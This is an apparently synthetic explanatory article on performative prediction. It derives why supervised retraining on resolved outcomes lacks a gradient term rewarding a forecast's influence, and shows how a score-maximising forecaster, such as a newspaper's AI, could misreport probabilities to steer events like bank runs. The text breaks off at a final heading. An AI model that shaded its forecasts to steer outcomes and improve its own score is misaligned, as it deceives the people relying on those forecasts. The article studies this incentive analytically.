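# Why supervised retraining on resolved outcomes has no direct term rewarding a prediction's influence

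## What does it mean to retrain a forecaster on outcomes it helped cause?

A probabilistic forecaster is a person or program that assigns a probability to a future event, such as 0.3 to a run on a certain bank this month. At the end of the month, the *resolved outcome* is y = 1 if the run happened and y = 0 if it did not. In *supervised retraining*, developers store each question with its resolved outcome and adjust the forecasting program so that its forecasts fall closer to the stored outcomes. This is ordinary machine learning as long as forecasts don't affect events. But a public forecast about human behaviour often does affect events, because people read it and act on it. The outcome that enters the training data is then partly a consequence of the forecast.

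Social scientists studied such forecasts before machine learning existed. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) named the phenomenon. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public prediction can still come true after people react to it, provided the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first circulated in 2020, formulated the problem for machine learning.

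Developers now train language models on how events turned out. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast real-world events and scored its forecasts once the events had resolved. Its Brier score (for yes-or-no events, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the better-scoring of a model's own answers more likely, rather than correcting the model directly towards a stored outcome. Training on outcomes creates a feedback loop when somebody publishes the forecasts, people respond to them, and the developers then train on those same events. There is no loop if the event was over before the model made its forecast, as when developers hide everything after a certain date and quiz the model on what followed, because the forecast cannot have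 affected the event.

### Once round the loop

Merton's own illustration was a bank. The fictitious Last National Bank is solvent in 1932, a rumour spreads that it is not, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turned the story into a formula. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and if the newspaper prints the probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

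f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Suppose the program outputs 0.3 this month and the newspaper prints it. Some readers move their money and others don't, and by the formula, the probability of a run is then about 0.246. No run happens that month, so y = 0. The developers store the question and the 0 as a training pair. In the simplest version of the procedure, they don't store the printed 0.3 or the readers' reaction. They couldn't store the 0.246, because nobody observed it.

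The forecaster is then updated using a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a forecast was given the outcome. Lower is better. From here on, the loss is half the squared error, (p − y)²/2. The half simplifies later formulas and doesn't change which forecast is best. For the printed forecast, the loss is (0.3 − 0)²/2 = 0.045.

The *gradient* is the slope of the loss: how fast it rises as the forecast goes up. With y held at 0, raising the forecast from 0.3 to 0.31 adds about 0.003 to the loss, so the slope there is 0.3. Training moves the forecast downhill, against the slope, and the *learning rate* sets how far. At a learning rate of 0.1 the forecast drops by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, to 0.27. Had there been a run, the same rule would have raised it to 0.37. (A neural network has a great many adjustable numbers, or parameters, and training computes a slope for each of them. Here the forecaster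 has one adjustable number, the forecast itself.)

Learning rates are usually small because any single outcome is a crude guide to the probability behind it. An event with probability 0.246 still resolves as 0 or 1, and only many small steps average the outcomes out. Training too long on the same outcomes undoes this averaging. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for enough passes may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%.

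Next month the same question comes up, and the newspaper prints 0.27. Depositors now react to 0.27 instead of 0.3, and the formula gives a run probability of about 0.217. Retraining has changed the forecast, and the new forecast has changed the probability of a run, which determines what the next training pair is likely to contain.

### The reaction function

The *reaction function* f(p) is the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has announced p. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) also uses this name. The function can have almost any shape, but most of the discussion depends on whether it is flat, rises or falls. The formulas in this table are invented for illustration.

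| Shape | Example | f(p) | Probability after announcing 0.2 | Probability after announcing 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: no influence | Rain tomorrow | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rising: self-fulfilling | A borrower defaults | 0.1 + 0.6p | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Falling: self-defeating | A traffic jam on one route | 0.7 − 0.6p | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Merton's example of the flat case was Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. A forecast that is never shared or used also has a flat reaction function, whatever its subject; Grunberg and Modigliani called such predictions private. The borrower example comes from Perdomo and colleagues. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the traffic example, the forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. In their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*,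 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe that when a navigation service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Perdomo and colleagues also give an extreme falling case, in which the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, so no forecast can match the probability it produces.

Whether f rises or falls depends on what people do when they expect others to act. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a population of "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because a bank that everyone else is leaving is a bad place to keep savings, while drivers choosing a route are hermits. Palacio-Vera also points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the reaction depends on how far the public believes the forecast,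 so a forecaster would need to know its own credibility to know f, and may never learn it. The retraining loop doesn't require it to, since the developers need only the outcomes.

The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives three conditions for a prediction to influence its outcome: somebody has to find it credible, somebody has to use it, and the system it is about has to be sensitive to that use. If any of these is missing, f is flat. The article also separates two kinds of sensitivity that a training record would not distinguish. A teacher who hears that a pupil will flourish may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may mark the pupil's essays more generously, which changes only the grade. Predictive policing raises the same difficulty, since extra patrols in a predicted "hotspot" will record more crime there even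 if the amount of crime stays the same. The reaction function as defined here covers changes in the event itself and assumes that the record is correct.

Another simplification is that f doesn't change over time, so printing 0.3 in March has the same effect as printing 0.3 in June. Real readers remember past forecasts, and if a newspaper had raised false alarms about several banks, f would presumably be flatter the next time.

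### Why a proper score needs an event that ignores the report

Squared error is a popular loss because it rewards honesty. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q can do no better, in expectation, than to report q, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. For half the squared error this takes one line to check. If the event has probability q regardless of the report, the expected loss of reporting p is

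(p − q)²/2 + q(1 − q)/2.

The report affects only the left-hand term, which is zero at p = q. The other term is the loss that remains because the event itself is unpredictable. For a fair coin, even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.125. Other strictly proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, penalise errors differently but have the same best report, so *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) can compare several of them as training rewards for language models without changing the answer the models should reach.

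The argument needs q to stay where it is while p varies. If the report can move the event, f(p) takes the place of q and the expected loss becomes

(p − f(p))²/2 + f(p)(1 − f(p))/2.

Now both terms depend on p. A report can reduce the left-hand term by being accurate and the other by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1. These two aims may conflict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions have exactly one self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is accurate once announced, yet give an inaccurate report a better expected score.

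In their bank example, printing 0.3 leads to a run with probability 0.246 and has an expected loss of about 0.094. Printing 1, which forecasts a certain run, raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and has an expected loss of 0.027, the lowest any forecast can achieve on this curve. A forecaster that knew f and cared only about its expected score would print 1, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

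### Three claims about the same bank

The conclusion that training a forecaster on such outcomes will teach it to cause bank failures combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

*The forecast influenced the outcome* is a claim about depositors. It is true of the bank because f is not flat. The probability of a run is 0.246 after the program prints 0.3 and would be 0.081 if it printed 0. How the developers train the program doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and nobody can tell whether it is true from a record of accurate forecasts alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can steer events so that they behave as if drawn from its published probabilities. An observer who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good. Merton had the same worry about the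 human prophet, who will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

*A lower loss was available through influence.* Testing this claim means comparing the expected losses of different announcements, each with the reaction it would provoke. In the bank example, the claim is true when the newspaper prints 0.3, because its expected loss is 0.094 and another announcement would bring it down to 0.027. Influence alone doesn't make the claim true, since a forecaster that already prints 1 has plenty of influence over this bank but can't lower its loss by printing something else. Heitzig makes a similar claim, that a predictor scored against what actually happens can, "at least in principle", lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether a given training procedure would move a program towards the answer with the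 lower loss.

The training step does not directly reward influence. Rewarding influence would mean shifting the program towards a forecast because of what announcing that forecast does to the event. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper has printed 0.3 for a long time and the developers have stored the outcomes, about 24.6% of which were runs. Measured against those outcomes, a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.377, four times that of 0.3, and the best forecast is 0.246.

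A forecast of 1 does very badly on the stored data, but no forecast does better once published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a new forecaster's loss after deployment equals its loss on the existing data plus the change in loss caused by its deployment altering the data. They call improvement in the first part *learning* and improvement in the second *steering*. For a switch from 0.3 to 1, the loss after deployment is 0.377 − 0.350 = 0.027. The benefit of publishing 1 comes entirely from the −0.350, which depends on runs that have not happened and so are not in the stored pairs.

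What follows concerns only the claim about the training step, which can be false even if the other two are true. When the bank survived the month, the update moved the forecast from 0.3 to 0.27, away from the forecast with the lowest expected loss. If a run occurs, the update instead raises the forecast to 0.37. That step depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so it includes no reward for helping to cause the run. It would have had the same size and direction if the newspaper had never printed the forecast and the depositors had panicked for other reasons.

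## What does one update contain, and what does it leave out?

A short derivation generalizes the bank's update, from 0.3 to 0.27, to any forecast and any reaction function. It shows the average direction of the updates and which part of the expected loss's slope they leave out.

### The update for one outcome, and on average

When the forecaster is a neural network, the developers cannot set the forecast p directly. They adjust the parameters, written together as θ, and p changes as a result. With the outcome y kept at its stored value, the loss (p − y)²/2 has slope p − y with respect to the forecast. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the parameters is

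(p − y) ∇p.

∇p is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving the rate at which the forecast changes as that parameter increases. p − y sets the direction and size of the correction, and ∇p determines how it is distributed across the parameters. Because the network uses the same parameters for every question, correcting its forecast about the bank also shifts its forecasts about other things. The reaction function does not appear in the formula.

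It enters only when one averages over outcomes. If the newspaper prints p, the event happens with probability f(p), so y averages f(p) and the average gradient is

(p − f(p)) ∇p.

Training reduces the loss, so on average it moves the forecast p towards f(p), the probability that followed the announcement. The factor p − f(p) is the *accuracy part* of the slope, and it is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every differentiable proper scoring rule. The average update is f(p) − p multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule. For half the squared error, the factor is 1. For the logarithmic loss, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which makes corrections larger near 0 and 1 but doesn't change their direction.

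### The influence term

The expected loss of announcing p, with the public's reaction counted, is

R(p) = f(p) · (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − f(p)) · p²/2.

This is the earlier formula for expected loss, rearranged by outcome. The forecast now has two roles, since it determines the loss for each outcome and also how often each outcome occurs. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, treats this double dependence as the main difficulty of the subject. Developers choose the loss function, but the environment governs how the data respond, and a loss with a single valley can turn into an expected loss with several. Differentiating R with respect to p in both roles gives

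R′(p) = (p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1/2 − p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The added piece, f′(p)(1/2 − p), is the *influence term*. Its bracket is the loss if the event happens minus the loss if it doesn't, (1 − p)²/2 − p²/2. So the influence term measures how much a slightly higher forecast raises the event's probability, multiplied by how much worse the score is when the event happens.

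The sign of the influence term depends on the reaction function f and on whether the forecast is above or below one half. When a self-fulfilling forecast is below one half, the loss is larger if the event happens, and lowering the forecast makes the event less likely. Including the influence term would therefore push the forecast further down. Above one half, it would push the forecast further up. For a self-defeating forecast, the extra push would be towards one half in both cases. The term is zero if f is flat, and also when the forecast is exactly one half, because both outcomes then give a loss of 0.125.

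In the bank example, the slope of the reaction function at 0.3 is 1. The accuracy part there is 0.054 and the influence term is 0.2, nearly four times as large, and both would lower the forecast. The forecast with the lowest expected loss on that curve is 1, so even an update that counted influence would at first move away from it, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes.

Under the logarithmic loss, which is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, the influence term becomes

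f′(p) log((1 − p)/p).

Under log loss, the influence part has the same sign as under squared error at every forecast. It grows without limit as the forecast p approaches 0 or 1, but the accuracy part grows faster because it carries the factor 1/(p(1 − p)). Near 0 and 1, the influence part is therefore smaller relative to the accuracy part than it is under squared error. At a forecast of 0.01, its relative size is about a tenth of what it is under squared error.

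### A linear example at 0.4

Suppose the reaction function is f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p. The event has a 28% chance if the forecaster announces 0, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by three points. If the forecaster announces 0.4, the probability is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.4, so the forecast is self-consistent. As before, the forecast is the only adjustable number, and the learning rate is 0.1.

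| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Loss | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Slope, p − y | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Forecast after the update | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Each outcome moves the forecast, but the moves cancel on average because 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.40.

A slightly lower forecast would nevertheless have had a lower expected loss. The influence term is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.03, so an update that included it would leave the forecast at 0.397 on average. That forecast is slightly inaccurate, since the event would then have probability 0.3991, but it makes the outcome with the higher loss slightly less likely, and the expected loss falls from 0.12 to about 0.1199. The score-maximising forecast is lower still, but supervised retraining does not push the forecast in that direction.

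### Why the term is missing

Training software computes gradients from a *computation graph*, a record of every operation that led from the parameters to the forecast and from the forecast to the loss. It works backward through these operations to find how much each parameter contributed to the loss. The stored outcome enters the graph as a fixed number read from a file. The forecast affected that outcome through the newspaper and its readers, but the graph contains no operations for this influence, so the software can't include it in the gradient.

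Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, that retraining uses samples collected after the public has reacted, but those samples do not show how the distribution would change if the developers deployed a different model. Perdomo and colleagues note a practical advantage, which is that developers can run their *repeated gradient descent* without knowing anything about f. The method takes one gradient step on the data from each deployment and requires only that the loss be differentiable in the parameters.

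For a yes-or-no event, the developers could not restore the path just by adding a simulation of the depositors to the graph. A simulated outcome is 1 if a random number falls below f(p) and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in p almost never changes the outcome, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere. The approach can work for outcomes that vary smoothly, such as the amount of money withdrawn, if the simulation starts from a baseline amount and shifts it according to the forecast. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the missing part of the gradient in this way.

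Oesterheld and colleagues express the difference with a *stop-gradient* symbol, ⊥. A quantity marked with ⊥ keeps its value but counts as a constant in gradient calculations. For example, p × ⊥p has the same value as p², which is 0.16 at p = 0.4, but its slope there is 0.4 instead of 0.8. They point out in a footnote that no ordinary function behaves like this. The symbol stands for commands in programming libraries, such as "detach" in PyTorch.

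L(p, q) is the expected loss of announcing p when the event has probability q, and f(p) is the event's probability when p is announced. The full derivative is the slope of L(p, f(p)). Supervised retraining instead follows the slope of L(p, ⊥f(p)), where the stop-gradient operator ⊥ treats f(p) as a constant during differentiation. The two expressions have the same value at every forecast, so a chart of the forecaster's average loss could not show which slope its training had used. Supervised retraining needs no explicit stop-gradient command, because the outcomes are numbers read from a file and already have no gradient.

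Another way to put it is that retraining takes the gradient *inside* the expectation. An expectation is an average weighted by probability, here over the event's happening and not happening. With E for that average and ℓ for the loss on a single outcome, the two orders of working are

inside: E[∇ℓ(p, y)]  outside: ∇E[ℓ(p, y)].

Taking the gradient inside the average means finding the slope of the loss for each outcome and then averaging the slopes. At p = 0.4 this gives 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. Taking it outside means averaging the losses first and then finding how that average changes with p. Raising the forecast to 0.41 changes both the losses and the weights, which go from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.403 and 0.597. The shift in weights adds an influence term of 0.3 × (0.18 − 0.08) = 0.03 to the slope. In ordinary supervised learning, the weights don't depend on the model, so the order makes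 no difference.

### Do many noisy updates add up to the full gradient?

This result seems to conflict with the theory of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. In that theory, the gradient from a random sample is noisy but *unbiased*, meaning that it averages out to the gradient of the expected loss. The recorded outcomes are real draws from f(p), so they already include the forecast's effect on readers, and the recorded losses do average out to R(p). So the gradients would seem to average out to R′(p) over enough months, with the influence term included.

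The objection is right about the losses, but its conclusion about the gradients doesn't follow. Each update is based on how the loss on one outcome would change if the forecast changed and the outcome stayed the same. The average over many outcomes is the slope of L(p, q) with q fixed at f(p). The updates are therefore unbiased estimates of that slope, but as estimates of the slope of R they are biased by exactly the size of the influence term. Oesterheld and colleagues derive this equality for a forecaster that makes a prediction, sees one outcome and updates immediately. They add that updating on a batch of outcomes estimates the same gradient with less noise.

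In the linear example, one update moves the forecast up by 0.06 or down by 0.04, much more than a difference of 0.003. Averaging a thousand independent updates, all starting from 0.4, would reduce the typical error to about 0.0015. That is barely enough to distinguish 0.400 from 0.397, and the average would be near 0.400. More data would only make that estimate more precise.

The function also changes during training. If the event happens and the forecast rises to 0.46, the event's probability in the next draw is 0.418, and the next update is unbiased for the loss at that new probability. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) reports that Drusvyatskiy and Xiao analysed retraining as biased descent on the fixed distribution that a stable model brings about, with the bias shrinking to zero as training proceeds. That distribution is a different reference point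 from R, but their description has no influence term either.

A detailed enough record can still contain evidence of influence. Suppose the newspaper printed 0.38 in some months and 0.42 in others, and the developers kept the printed forecasts. The event would happen in 39.4% of the first set of months and 40.6% of the second, and comparing these rates would reveal the slope of 0.3. The gap would reach twice its typical error after about 13,000 outcomes at each forecast. But supervised retraining computes the slope of the loss separately for each stored pair and does not compare outcomes across forecasts.

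Methods that estimate the influence term must get the comparison another way. In *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) deploy slightly altered versions of a model and measure how the data shift. Cyffers and colleagues construct a separate unbiased estimator for the term, which they would not need if ordinary gradients already supplied it on average.

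### The general identity

The same split holds for any differentiable loss and any kind of data, provided that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. Let z be a data point, such as a question with its outcome, and let P(z; θ) be its probability when the developers deploy a model with parameters θ. The expected loss is the sum of ℓ(z; θ) P(z; θ) over all possible data points. Differentiating each product gives one piece from the loss and another from the probability. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the result is

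∇E[ℓ(z; θ)] = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log P(z; θ)].

The added term is now the loss multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the data. Because P covers everything in the data, this term also includes any effect a forecast on one question has on the outcome of another. Supervised retraining omits these effects too.

Izzo and colleagues arrive at the same identity by giving the model's two roles separate parameters. Their *decoupled loss* L(θ₁, θ₂) is the expected loss of a model with parameters θ₁ on the data that follow deployment of a model with parameters θ₂. They write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients of this loss with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, evaluated at θ₁ = θ₂. Repeated gradient descent uses only ∇₁.

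| | Outcomes held fixed | Effect of changing the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Izzo and colleagues | ∇₁ | ∇₂ |
| Any loss | E[∇ℓ] | E[ℓ ∇log P] |
| Yes-or-no forecast, half the squared error | p − f(p) | f′(p)(1/2 − p) |
| Linear example at p = 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 |

When developers train on old records, the forecast that influenced readers is separate from the forecast being scored. The newspaper may have printed 0.40 in March, while by June the forecaster outputs 0.43 on the same question. A June update on the March outcome has slope 0.43 − y, which averages 0.03, so the update pulls the forecast back towards 0.40. Changing the parameters in June cannot alter the forecast that influenced readers in March.

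The log-probability version shows what kind of credit is missing. In the linear example, raising the forecast changes log P at a rate of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if the event happens and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 if it doesn't. Multiplying these rates by the losses of 0.18 and 0.08 gives 0.135 and −0.04, which average 0.03. Hamaguchi and colleagues subtract the average loss before multiplying, which leaves the overall average unchanged and makes each outcome's term easier to interpret. The terms are then 0.045 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, and both would lower the forecast. A lower forecast would make a repeat of the outcome less likely if the event happened, when the loss is above average, and more likely if it didn't, when the loss is below average. The supervised update contains no adjustment of this kind for either outcome.

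We can check the formulas on a loan example with known solutions, which Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues adapt from a coin-flip model by Perdomo and colleagues. Applicants have a feature X equal to 1 or −1. The bank predicts a repayment probability of 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the bank's influence. With half the squared error as the loss, the accuracy part of the gradient is (1 − ε)θ − μ and the influence term is −εθ. The accuracy part alone is zero at θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the full gradient is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), matching the two solutions in both papers. If μ and ε are both 0.2, these values are 0.25 and about 0.33, so counting influence would make the bank's predictions more extreme.

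The omitted part of the gradient is not inherently harmful. Hamaguchi and colleagues use the example of a seller who loses customers by raising profit margins. If a margin of m euros leads to sales of 100 − 10m units, profit is highest at 5 euros. Training on stored sales treats the sales figure as fixed, so a higher margin always looks better, and training would keep raising it until it reached 10 euros and nobody bought anything. Reaching 5 euros requires a gradient that includes the margin's effect on customers. Omitting this term is a mistake for a seller, but for a public forecaster it removes a reward for steering events. It also leaves the forecaster with a higher expected loss than it could otherwise have reached.

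### No reward is not a penalty

A forecast can still influence the event even though the update has no influence term. In the linear example, a forecast of 0.4 affects the event, and the average update is zero. The average update is the same for an accurate forecast whether it helped cause the event or only anticipated it.

In the bank example, this neutrality could be harmful. The reaction function has self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the average update is zero at each of them. If the newspaper has been printing 0.9, the bank has a 90% chance of a run, compared with 10% if it had been printing 0.1. Supervised retraining doesn't reward the forecaster for the extra runs, but it also doesn't lower the forecast from 0.9 on average, because the forecast is accurate.

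A penalty on influence would need its own term in the loss, such as one that grows with the difference between f(p) and the probability of a run if the newspaper had printed nothing. To compute that term, the developers would have to know how readers react to forecasts, which the stored pairs of question and outcome don't show.

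## What would the forecaster do if the missing term were present?

Suppose the developers could supply the influence term, so that the average update followed the full slope R′(p). In the linear example, where f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p, that slope is

R′(p) = (0.7p − 0.28) + 0.3(0.5 − p) = 0.4p − 0.13,

which is zero at p = 0.325. Starting from 0.4, each update would on average close 4% of the remaining gap, so the forecast would be halfway to 0.325 after about 17 updates. When the forecaster announces 0.325, the event has probability 0.28 + 0.0975 = 0.3775. The forecast then understates the risk by about five percentage points, and further training would not correct it.

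The *score-maximising forecast*, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss when its effect on the event counts, is 0.325 here. Its expected loss is about 0.1189, against 0.12 for the accurate forecast. Inaccuracy adds (0.325 − 0.3775)²/2, or about 0.0014, but the loss from the event's own unpredictability falls from 0.12 to about 0.1175, because an event with probability 0.3775 is slightly easier to predict than one with probability 0.4. Forecasts below 0.325 have a higher expected loss, and at 0.25 it is back to 0.12 because the extra inaccuracy cancels the whole gain.

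Supervised retraining does not drift towards 0.325, because the stop-gradient removes the influence term.

### Towards events that are easier to predict

The same calculation for the other reaction functions gives the following results, again with half the squared error as the loss.

| Event | f(p) | Self-consistent forecast | Score-maximising forecast | Event's probability after the score-maximising forecast |
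|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Linear example | 0.28 + 0.3p | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.378 |
| Default on a loan | 0.1 + 0.6p | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Traffic jam | 0.7 − 0.6p | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.427 |
| Bank run | the bank's curve | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | 1 | 0.946 |

Wherever the forecast influences the event, the event's probability ends up further from 50% than it would after a self-consistent forecast. In the traffic example, the forecast itself moves towards 50%. Overstating the risk of a jam keeps some drivers away, which makes a jam less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

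For a straight-line reaction function with slope a and self-consistent forecast s, the score-maximising forecast is

s + a(s − 1/2)/(1 − 2a),

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. It is a special case of a formula that Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives for forecasts that pull an event's probability towards themselves. The distortion is severe for unlikely events. With a slope of 0.3, the score-maximising forecast is 0 whenever s is below about 0.21. A forecaster that maximised its score would announce no risk at all of events that might then have a probability of nearly 15%.

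The formula holds only for slopes below one half. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove a general version of this limit in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The expected loss after deployment is guaranteed to be convex, with no separate valleys, if influence is at most half the level at which retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge. For yes-or-no forecasts scored by half the squared error, convexity is guaranteed up to a slope of 1/2, and convergence is guaranteed below a slope of 1. Between those slopes, the best forecast is 0 or 1, as in the loan example, and retraining can converge to the worst forecast. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.125, while announcing either 0 or 1 gives 0.1.

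Miller and colleagues take such cases as a reason to minimise the deployed loss directly. They compare a stable model to an idea that sounds convincing only inside its own echo chamber. Squared error is equally low for good and bad outcomes that are equally predictable, so a lender who wants fewer defaults needs a loss that counts defaults. In the loan example, minimising squared error happens to help, since announcing 0 cuts the chance of default from 25% to 10%. On the bank's curve, however, the lowest loss comes with a near-certain run.

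### Does a better scoring rule exist?

Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster, human or machine, that knows the reaction function f and reports whatever maximises its expected score. The person who chooses the scoring rule does not know f. Their result that every strictly proper rule fails for some reaction function has a short proof. Suppose the public is so suggestible that the event's probability always equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. Every forecast is then accurate, but a strictly proper rule doesn't give them all the same expected score, and at least one scores better than 0.4. If the public is slightly less suggestible, so that 0.4 is the only self-consistent forecast, that other forecast becomes slightly inaccurate. Its expected score changes only slightly, so it is still higher than the score for 0.4. For example, if f has a slope of 0.95 and the loss is half the squared error,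 announcing 0 gives the event a probability of 0.02 and an expected loss of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for announcing 0.4.

Their next theorem applies even without such a suggestible public, which may be rare. A forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be both self-consistent and score-maximising only if the accuracy part and the influence term are both zero there. For half the squared error, that requires f(p) to equal p either at one half or at a point where f is flat. Oesterheld and colleagues draw the reaction function at random from smooth curves whose height and slope both vary continuously, and they prove that this coincidence has probability zero. Their assumption excludes events like rain, where f is flat everywhere. The theorem also doesn't bound the size of the misreport, which could be anything from negligible to the whole scale.

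### How large are the errors?

The size depends on the influence and on the scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that turns out to be accurate. For half the squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p)/2, with a minus sign because higher scores are better. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the inaccuracy of the score-maximising forecast amounts to

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

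The slope f′(p) is the strength of the influence. G′(p) is the rate at which an accurate forecaster's score changes as the event becomes more likely, so it measures the reward for steering. G″(p), the curvature of G, measures how heavily the rule penalises small inaccuracies. When the scoring rule is half the squared error, the right-hand side is |f′(p)| × |p − 1/2|. At 0.325 this is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, which equals the error in the linear example.

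No forecast is more than 0.5 away from one half, so under squared error the inaccuracy is at most half the slope. Under the logarithmic score the limit is lower, at about 0.22 times the slope, but a small absolute error can be a large relative one when the event is rare. For example, if the slope is 0.3 and the self-consistent forecast is 1%, the forecast that maximises the logarithmic score is about 0.29%. The event then has a probability of about 0.79%, nearly three times the forecast.

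Oesterheld and colleagues also computed score-maximising forecasts numerically. For two outcomes, they used linear reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the self-consistent forecast. The largest errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. At that slope, the worst-case error under squared error is close to 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely and the forecast cannot go below 0 or above 1.

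For five outcomes, they used the quadratic score and 1,000 random reaction functions of the form f(p) = Ap, where p is a list of five probabilities. Each column of the matrix A is the distribution of outcomes that would follow if the forecaster declared one particular outcome certain. They drew every column uniformly from all possible distributions. They abandoned 52 of the functions because the computation had not finished within two minutes, which left 948.

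| Distance from the score-maximising forecast | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the probabilities it produces (inaccuracy) | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1, so the typical misreport was noticeable but not enormous. Inaccuracy had a correlation of only 0.31 with the strength of the influence. It correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal probability. That fits the formula for two outcomes, in which the reward for steering grows with distance from one half.

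I would not read the averages as estimates for real audiences, because the random matrices are not modelled on real audiences. The averages also describe a forecaster that knows A exactly and finds the best report, which a trained learner may not do.

### A remedy for two outcomes

By this bound, the inaccuracy is small if G′(p)/G″(p) is small at every forecast. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, in which G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp) for some large K. The ratio is then 1/K everywhere, so the inaccuracy is at most the slope divided by K. In the linear example, K = 30 limits it to one percentage point. The score-maximising forecast becomes about 0.414, and the event's probability about 0.404. The forecaster now overstates the risk slightly, because under this rule accurate forecasts of likely events score best.

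The rule's drawback is extremely uneven stakes. With K = 30, a one-point misreport is penalized about 148 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth of a point requires K = 300 and raises that ratio to about 5 × 10²¹. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it would be unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI system trained with the rule might also forecast much worse near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

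Chan instead tries an audit, with a fine that grows with the squared gap between the forecast and the probability the event had beforehand. In the linear example, scoring by the full squared error and adding a fine equal to the squared gap moves the score-maximising forecast from 0.325 to about 0.379. No finite multiple of this fine brings it to the honest report of 0.4. Near 0.4, halving the misreport quarters the fine but only halves the gain from influence, so a small enough misreport still improves the expected score after the fine. The auditor would also have to know the right probability already, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

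### Why three outcomes are harder

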